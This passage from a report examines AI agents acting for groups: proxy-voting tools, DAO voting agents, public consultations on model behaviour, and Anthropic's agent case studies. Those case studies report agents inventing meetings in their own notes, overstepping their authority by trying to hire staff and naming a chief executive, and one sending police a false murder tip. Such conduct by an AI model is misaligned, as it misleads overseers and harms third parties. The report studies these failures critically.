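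Comparing those votes with the previous year's would not isolate the system's effect either. JPMorgan had planned to remove outside recommendations from its internal voting systems by the end of 2024, so its voting may have changed before it adopted Proxy IQ. The proposals and investor sentiment changed too. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that average support for shareholders' own proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, while the number of proposals fell. In late September, J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Investment stewardship* page still showed engagement statistics for 2025 and did not mention Proxy IQ. The public record so far shows that the bank changed its process, but not whether its votes became better or worse for clients as a result.

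### Copying a proxy adviser with a page of instructions

Because so little is known about Proxy IQ, the political scientist Andrew Hall built an imitation, which he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He gave a Claude model instructions based on ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and linking executives' pay to performance. He compared its recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals with ISS's. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of the proposals.

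This suggests that a general-purpose model can do much of a proxy adviser's routine work, but the test was small. A match rate above 90% on 35 proposals means at least 32 matches, and a system with 32 matches could have a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 98%. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions using the same 35 proposals, which would make the match rate higher than it would be on new ones. The test also didn't measure agreement with the investors whose shares are at stake, since nobody asked them.

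Small changes in the wording of the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted the rate of agreement. Hall concludes that a manager cannot escape ideology by delegating to an AI system, because much of the ideology moves into the instructions. He also found that changes to the text of a proposal could flip the AI's recommendation.

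The cooperative's members could easily approve a mandate to protect "the long-term value of the building" without noticing that "the comfort of residents" would have led to different repairs. To check for this, they could run the agent with several wordings they consider equivalent and send any decision on which its answers differ to the general meeting. Hall recommends similarly warning voters when small changes in a proposal's wording would change the AI's advice.

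Hall also built an agent to represent only himself. He first worked with Claude to write down his views on how companies should be run. The agent then recommended voting against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, for reasons he recognised as his own. One success on one proposal is weak evidence, but this approach at least starts from the investor's own views. The Stanford students trained their agents in much the same way, with mixed results.

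### Asking investors directly

Asset managers can also let a fund's investors decide how to vote their portion of its shares, which is called pass-through voting. Few people want to study thousands of proposals, so most programmes for individuals let the investor pick a voting policy from a short list, and the manager applies it at every company.

Vanguard (2026) offers investors five voting policies for its American index funds. One follows each company's board, one focuses on investors' wealth, and one gives weight to environmental and social issues. Another copies how other shareholders vote, and the last leaves the decision to the fund. BlackRock lets many institutional clients choose from 16 policies written by proxy advisers, and lets some use their own.

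| Programme and measure | Eligible | Taking part in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, number of investors | about 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% |
| Vanguard, value of investments | about $4 trillion | $151 billion | 3.8% |
| BlackRock, value of investments | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion | 23% |

The number of Vanguard investors taking part rose more than sixfold in a year, from 82,000, but nearly 98% of those eligible still were not taking part. That percentage is approximate because the count of 22 million eligible investors dates from February and the count of participants from later in the year. In 2025, Vanguard reported a higher figure, close to 10%, for participation by value among clients who held the eligible funds directly with the company.

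BlackRock's higher share probably reflects its many institutional clients, such as pension funds, which have staff to choose a voting policy. But a pension fund is also an agent, and when it picks a policy for a million future pensioners, most of them may still have expressed no preference.

Investors say they want more influence than they use. In research by Vanguard, 83% of investors said that asset managers should consider their preferences, and 57% wanted to take part in voting programmes. The gap between 57% and 2.3% may arise because some investors don't know that the programme exists, some trust the manager, and some said yes in the survey but would never get round to taking part.

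Investors who did choose a policy disagreed. In 2026, policies that followed the company's board accounted for 38% of the selections by value, the wealth-focused policy for 22% and the environmental and social one for 12%. Another 28% went to the fund's own policy, so some people actively chose to let the manager decide. Among clients who held their funds directly with Vanguard, 38% of those under 30 chose the environmental and social policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Applying a single policy to everyone would go against many of these choices, whether a person or an AI system did it.

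An investor's choice of policy still reveals little about what she wants in a particular case. If she picks the environmental policy because of climate change, she also gets its positions on executive pay and mergers, which she may never have read. An AI system could show her a few real proposals on which the policies differ, ask how she would vote, and suggest the closest policy. She would then have some idea of the consequences of her choice, and a manager could carry out that choice without asking an AI system to interpret her views at every meeting.

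#### When silence counts as agreement

People can also give a standing voting instruction. Torrenzano describes a programme, which the SEC approved in September 2025, that lets individual shareholders have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends. This increases turnout and requires no AI, but it can change the result of a vote.

*SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes a 2025 vote at Goldman Sachs on $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives. About a third of the votes cast were against, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. If those holders had all given instructions to follow the board, the opposition would have fallen from a third of the votes to a quarter without anyone changing their mind. An AI system that votes for silent investors has a similar effect, in whichever direction its designer chooses.

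### Organisations whose members vote with tokens

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members make decisions by voting with digital tokens. The rules are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls, and in some DAOs a program also carries out the decisions automatically. Many DAOs run financial services, and their members vote on matters such as interest rates or grants. Anyone who buys the right tokens can vote, usually with one vote per token. If the cooperative worked this way, a member who bought 30 of 100 tokens would have 30 votes on the roof.

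Turnout in DAOs is very low. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, cites an average of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional companies. Other work it cites found that turnout had fallen to 1% or 2% in the latest votes. Voting power is also concentrated. Across 342 DAOs, holders with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

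Some DAOs let members delegate their votes. Researchers studied this practice in 18 DAOs, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, members had delegated 17% of the tokens, and small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones. People who voted often attracted more delegations, which suggests that members had some idea whom they were choosing. But the most popular delegates collected a large share of the tokens, and many delegates did not vote much. Online hubs that helped members find delegates increased delegation and turnout.

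An AI delegate would at least cast its votes. Balietti and colleagues suggest that agents could alert members to proposals that matter to them, or vote according to preferences that members set in advance. They also warn that members could lose control if agents did most of the voting. If thousands of small holders used the same model, its voting tendencies could affect results as much as those of a popular human delegate.

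#### Plans and working systems

Much of the AI voting that DAOs discuss is still only planned. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents in February 2026. Members of Arbitrum, a large DAO, have discussed a similar idea. Hall mentions that NEAR, another blockchain project, is building AI delegates, but that is not evidence that members use the delegates or that the delegates vote as members would.

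Ailve DAO, an attempt to combine AI with a DAO, goes further. According to Balietti and colleagues, its AI agent manages all proposals, including the voting, and can pay out funds automatically. Its design shows that this is technically possible, but they report no results, so it is unclear whether its members are better off.

### DAO-AI's test on past votes

The largest test of AI voting in DAOs used past proposals, so the AI's votes had no effect. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. For each, the agent collected the text, forum discussion, voting pattern and market reaction. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then chose the option it expected to do most for the organisation's long-term growth. It did not try to find out what individual members wanted.

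The agent's choice matched the outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average voter. Capponi and colleagues take this as support for using such an agent in place of an average voter.

The two averages are not comparable, however, because one is taken over proposals and the other over people. Suppose a DAO votes on 100 proposals, of which 90 are unanimous and 10 split evenly. Someone who votes on all 100 will agree with about 95% of the outcomes. Someone with the same opinions who votes only on the 10 disputed proposals will agree with about 50%. Capponi and colleagues also give results by type of proposal, which allow a fairer comparison.

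| Type of proposal | Number | Voters agreed with the outcome | DAO-AI agreed with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighted by the number of proposals in each row, the voters' average is about 88%, which reduces the agent's lead from 16 percentage points to about four.

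Most of the votes were also easy to predict. In the typical proposal, the winning option had 99% of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had no more than 60%, the agent matched the outcome only 54.2% of the time. Members most need someone to represent their own view in these cases.

The agent might have gained an unfair advantage from seeing votes as they came in, so Capponi and colleagues reran it with only the information available when each proposal appeared. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes. This largely removes the concern about leaked votes, though some of the older results could have been in the model's training data. The high match rate also shows that most outcomes were easy to predict. However, the agent did not clearly choose better than people. The price of the DAO's token rose about half the time after two-option decisions that the agent endorsed,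 much as it did after the decisions that members actually made.

### Why matching past outcomes says little about serving members

As with digital twins, a high rate of agreement is impressive only if a simple rule would score much lower. BlackRock voted as company management recommended on about 88% of proposals in 2025–26, so a program that always copied management would have matched about 88% of its votes. The same rule would predict results at American companies even better. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) found that management's own proposals received average support of 95.6% in 2025.

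Low turnout creates a separate problem, because the outcome reflects only the wishes of those who voted. Suppose six of the cooperative's 100 members vote on a gas boiler, five for and one against. An agent that predicts approval has matched the outcome, but support among all 100 members could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. Matching a hundred such votes would not narrow the range for any of them, unless there was some reason to think that the 94 absent members' views are similar to those of the six who voted.

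There is often reason to doubt that voters represent the whole group, because they tend to have more at stake and, in a DAO, may own most of the tokens. In DAO-AI's results on close votes, the agent sided on average with 67% of the people who voted but only 45% of the voting power. Whether it represented members well on those proposals depends on whether members are counted by person or by token, and the test can't show which is right.

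A better test would start with people who had not voted. The cooperative could choose 30 members at random, explain the boiler proposal to each and compare their answers with the agent's. It could report the results for close votes separately. An asset manager could do the same with a sample of its clients. This would be harder for a DAO because its members are anonymous. One person can hold tokens under many addresses, so a random sample of addresses is not a random sample of people.

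## Public consultations on how AI should behave

AI companies have also asked samples of the public how their models should behave. Here the collective is everyone a model affects, and the mandate is the document the developer trains the model to follow. This matters to the housing cooperative too, because its agent runs on a model that a developer has already trained.

### Collective Constitutional AI

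In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a model on principles that came from members of the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first of its kind. They adapted Constitutional AI, an existing method in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices to train the final model.

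The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race, because the recruitment firm's tools did not allow it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

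Polis then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. A simple count would favour whatever the larger group liked, so the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 60 of the cooperative's members tend to vote one way and 40 another. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a rule, it has 74 supporters and scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A rule that 70% of each group support has only 70 supporters but scores 0.49, so it ranks higher.

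*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if it forms a distinct group in the voting data. If only three of the 60 members, all night workers, oppose drilling from nine in the morning, a rule that permits the drilling scores 0.95.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. They thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. They merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

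#### How the public model differed

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

The public model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

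On political questions, the public model's answers were slightly less similar to Americans' opinions than the standard model's, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's principles on impartiality led the model to decline such questions more often. Following the public's principles may therefore make a model's answers less like the public's own opinions, but this need not be a failure, since people can hold strong opinions and still want an assistant that stays out of politics.

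These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. Similarly, a cooperative that checked only whether its agent was polite and good at arithmetic would not know whether the agent followed the cooperative's mandate.

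### OpenAI's collective alignment

Two years later, OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of writing rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed five to 20 prompts each. All of them could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. One sample, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini.

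OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same four answers according to the document, which the participants never read. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Model Spec.

That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so it might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Model Spec. Running the ranker without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to it.

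Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes:

- In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
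- In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. This was slower but caught subtler points, such as a wish for the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

#### Which changes OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt, weighing the participants' preferences against safety policy, existing product plans and practical constraints. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt the participants' wishes for tailored political content or for erotica for adults.

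OpenAI argues that participants judged individual answers and could not see risks that arise only at scale. One person may see no harm in a leaflet aimed at young renters, but a company whose model could write ten million of them has to consider mass manipulation. This is a reasonable argument for a trustee to make, but OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked them again. It did not check any of its final proposals with them, which it lists among the study's limitations.

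### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman object that Polis finds agreement on arbitrary comments, such as "The AI should always do the right thing". In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they propose moral graph elicitation, which asks people what they pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. OpenAI supported the work.

In the trial, 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the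 slogan protected, or about a time when they had acted on it. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

A cooperative member who first said "always take the cheapest quote" might end up with a card about whether neighbours on low incomes can afford to stay. A member who insisted on the thirty-year roof might end up with one about leaving a sound building to the next owners.

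Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another in a given context if it clarifies what was really important about the other, or balances the other with something else that matters. In the cooperative, "make repairs last, but spread the cost so that nobody has to leave" might count as wiser than either original value. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, called the moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

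The researchers used PageRank, a method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. So if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, some of B's support passes to C, even if nobody compared A with C.

#### Results and criticisms

Some 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations with similar samples, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question. Part of the difference may come from the experience, since people probably find a fifteen-minute interview about what matters to them more satisfying than clicking "agree".

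The researchers hoped that relevant experience would count without anyone having to appoint experts. They found 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, in which the most common value was "informed autonomy". That value rose to the top as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

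The stories are the method's weakest point. GPT-4 chose which values to connect and wrote each story to make moving from one value to the other look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been judging the storytelling. A fairer test would show half of them a story in which the move goes the other way. If most participants in each half agreed with the story they saw, the arrows would be weak evidence about the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and suggest using real stories from participants' own conversations.

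They also accept that their method cannot settle conflicts over power, where one side wins and the other loses. The dispute over the cooperative's roof may be one of these, since the eighty-year-old member and the thirty-year-old member could agree on the wisest value and still disagree about who pays. The researchers left for later the question of how a model trained on the graph would behave.

### What people say about letting AI decide or act

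The Collective Intelligence Project asks people more directly what they would delegate in Global Dialogues, a series of surveys. Each round surveys about 1,000 people in some 70 countries, who also vote on one another's answers. The table gives results from the ninth round. The first three rows are answers to one question about how participants would most like their community to make decisions. The other rows come from separate questions.

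| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I decide, and an AI system helps me understand the issues | 49.7% |
| A person decides on my behalf | 8.4% |
| An AI system decides on my behalf | 3.7% |
| I would be comfortable with an AI system attending a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| I would let an AI system represent my arguments | 26.6% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives | 36.6% |

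The number of people who thought AI could make better decisions than politicians was about ten times the number who wanted AI to decide for them. These answers are compatible, because someone can have a low opinion of politicians and still want to decide for themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that 77.2% would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI system sent them a report on how it would affect their household. On this evidence, members would probably prefer an agent that explains the boiler options to one that votes on them.

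People are similarly cautious about AI agents. In the sixth round, from August 2025, about eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if this made them slower. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 94% of those who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake.

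National polls from late 2026 had similar results. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reports that half of 1,442 Australians would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first. The most acceptable task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reports on a British poll of 2,000 adults, in which 34% would give agents no control. The most popular arrangement, with 27%, was an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval. Among people aged 55 and over, 47% would give agents no control, while 20% of those aged 25 to 34 would be comfortable with a high level of it.

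#### Differences between countries and over time

In Global Dialogues, about a third of participants in Asia trusted AI companies, while confidence in government was lower. Europeans leaned towards public institutions and regulation. Participants in Africa and the Middle East moderately trusted AI but strongly wanted human oversight. One global rule about who should supervise agents would therefore suit some regions much better than others.

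The share of respondents who agree that AI could make better decisions than politicians has hardly changed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reported slightly more agreement in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Agreement was 38% in August 2025 and 36.6% in the ninth round. In a random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone could move such a figure by three points either way, so these rounds are not good evidence of a trend.

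General attitudes to AI have shifted more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Ipsos surveys in 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. Such comparisons usually can't show whether individuals changed their minds. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, reports only general trends because its repeat of a 2022 survey in 17 countries used new samples.

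### How far the answers can guide a developer

Small differences in a question can change the apparent result. In September 2026, two surveys, each covering 37 countries, produced nearly opposite headlines. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. The Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that people were pessimistic about jobs and inequality. Both findings can be right, because a person may expect AI to be useful and still fear for their job.

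People also respond more favourably to questions about trust than to questions about permission. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes research by the consultancy Accenture in which 74% trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend. Only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval. A developer who wants to know what an agent may do should ask about particular actions.

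Organisers can also introduce errors when they summarise results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* states that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Another of its posts, *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, says that 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust their elected representatives. The second reading seems more likely to be correct, since the project's other posts put trust in chatbots at 55% to 57%. These separate figures do not show how many people trust chatbots more than their representatives.

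#### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have no settled view on how AI should behave. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of respondents in a global study said they did not feel they understood AI or when and how it is used. In pilots run by Huang and colleagues, participants were often confused until they saw sample statements. Their answers may be sincere, but the examples influence them more than they would influence the answers of people who had already thought about the subject.

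One remedy is to give people time to discuss the issues. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta and other companies, in which 503 people from India and the United States gave their considered views on agents. Huang and colleagues, whose participants voted on statements, agree that discussion could have produced more reflective principles. Discussion takes longer, though, and the organisers have to choose the briefing material.

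#### People who were not asked

Each consultation missed some people affected by AI. Collective Constitutional AI left out people who had never heard of AI, even though a landlord or employer may use it on them. OpenAI left out people who could not read English. Global Dialogues recruits online, and 67% of the ninth round's participants were under 35.

Huang and colleagues do not claim to speak for the American public, and they recommend more teaching and more time for communities that are new to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its ninth round a structured dialogue rather than a nationally representative poll. Yet it has elsewhere described the series as a representative sample of the globe, and its staff told a reader who asked about methods that the sample was "stratified" and "representative". The more cautious description fits better, since two thirds of the participants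 are under 35.

#### Who has the final say

The cooperative's members can adopt a mandate and dismiss an agent that ignores it, whereas people who take part in a company's consultation can only advise. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec, which users and businesses cannot override. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that a cooperative could not change itself.

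*AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former employee of the Arbitrum DAO, argues that no AI company has an amendment procedure that requires outside participation. Changing Arbitrum's constitution requires a vote of its members and takes 37 days. The essay overstates its case in saying that OpenAI's Model Spec involved no outside participation, but its main point stands because OpenAI's reviewers could reject anything the participants wanted.

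OpenAI presents collective alignment as an early experiment and acknowledges that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate. The Collective Intelligence Project is trying to gain influence another way. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes using survey answers to test how well models predict particular communities' views. Outsiders could run such tests without a company's permission, but the company would not have to act on the results.

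#### Principles that do not settle a case

Some of the public's principles were as vague as "look after the building". One from Collective Constitutional AI was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Asking more people does not make the answers more specific. *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) describes a survey of 80,508 people in which about a third of the hopes for AI were for more time, money or mental bandwidth. An agent could use any of these principles or hopes to justify either a cheap roof repair or an expensive one.

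Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that their own method left the model to settle conflicts between principles. They suggest also asking participants to judge particular cases. OpenAI did this and had the opposite problem, because it had to guess which general rule explained thousands of separate rankings. A cooperative could combine the two approaches by attaching a few decided cases to each principle in its mandate. For example, "Treat all floors fairly" would be clearer if the members had also voted on whether fixing a leak on the top floor comes before installing new lighting in the hall.

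The cases also need to cover agents' actions, because most of these consultations were about what chatbots say. In 2023, the moderators of Collective Constitutional AI removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An agent with an email account can report illegal activity, so the cooperative's members would need to decide whether an agent that finds a forged invoice may contact the police or must tell only the treasurer.

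## Case reports from organisations that run AI agents

In July 2026, an AI agent gave the police false information during a test. The test's designers had listed several things the agent must never do but had not considered forms. A group can use reports of such failures to find gaps in its own mandate. Some of the most detailed reports come from Anthropic, which runs agents built on its own Claude models and decides what to publish about them.

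### A staff shop with one goal

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that an agent ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that partnered with Anthropic, did the physical work.

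The agent's mandate was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, without letting the balance fall below zero. The published part also included how many products fitted in a slot, but did not specify whether the agent could offer discounts or give things away.

When customers asked, the agent handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. The agent quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost, and selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. Overall, the shop lost money.

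Customers noticed several of the agent's mistakes, but pointing them out didn't help much. One customer asked why the agent gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An agent's agreement with a complaint therefore doesn't show that it will change, so somebody has to check the following week whether it has.

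Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to grant requests. In a housing cooperative, the people making requests are also the people the agent acts for, so the problem is harder to spot. The agent may grant small favours to each member who asks, while the members who never ask share the cost.

The agent's records were unreliable too. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. After staff questioned this, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. An auditor relying on those notes would have believed the meeting happened. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode.

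### A supervisor built on the same model

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the changes that followed. The agent ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what each item had cost, look up suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, though a person still had to make the purchases. Anthropic also added a supervising agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

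The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop more than discounts. For example, one refund on a $10 item cancels the savings from avoiding five 20% discounts on it. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the supervisor.

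The supervisor ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and missed many of the same problems. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shop agent also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

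The failure most relevant to a collective occurred during a vote on what to call the supervising agent. One employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and the shop agent accepted this without evidence. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the agent confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control. One member of a cooperative could similarly tell its agent that the whole third floor wants a new carpet. The agent should count only votes that members cast themselves, through a channel the general meeting has approved.

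Procedures helped more than the supervisor. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent now had to research the price and delivery time. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the agent's promises became more realistic. Anthropic also credits better instructions and a separate agent for custom clothing, which let the first agent concentrate on food and drink.

The project cannot show how much each change contributed, because the changes overlapped and staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The mistakes in it do not indicate how often an ordinary shop would have such trouble, because many of the customers were AI company employees trying to make the agent misbehave. A cooperative's members would mostly just want their repairs done.

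### Bargaining for 69 people

The shop agent had one owner and many customers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 market in which 69 employees each had their own agent to buy and sell personal belongings. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded without consulting anyone.

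The interviews left gaps. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste well but didn't know he had the board, which it could have learned by asking one question. Anthropic says the ban on consulting people was a feature of the experiment, not how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

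The table compares people represented by Opus with people represented by Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
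| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did worse than those represented by Opus. They lost roughly 12% to 13% of the average sale price of about $20, whether they were buying or selling. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences may be too high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities to trade.

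Anthropic concludes that people did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. Statistical significance would have required at least 20 to choose Opus, so the test was too small to rule out a modest preference. The Haiku deals people rated were also hypothetical, because nobody exchanged those goods. Still, *Training AI to Govern for Us* mentions other negotiation research in which people with weaker agents did worse and often failed to notice.

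A price of $38 for a broken bike looks reasonable to a seller who doesn't know that another agent got $65 for it. Anthropic could measure the loss because it had sold the same items several times. A cooperative could make a similar comparison by occasionally asking a person, or an agent built on another model, to get a price for a job its usual agent has already negotiated.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. Model quality seems to have mattered more than instructions, at least among volunteers trading with colleagues.

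### A false tip to the police

In the July test, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the agent's instructions, which banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but "did not rule out form submissions".

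On 18 July, the agent reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It used the tip form to say it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The page contained no description, and the agent left the name and contact fields blank. A person with the same instructions would probably have counted a false murder tip as destructive without being told.

The direct harm was small. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Complaints could not have exposed this failure, because the police did not know that an AI system had sent the message, so finding it required a review of the agent's own records.

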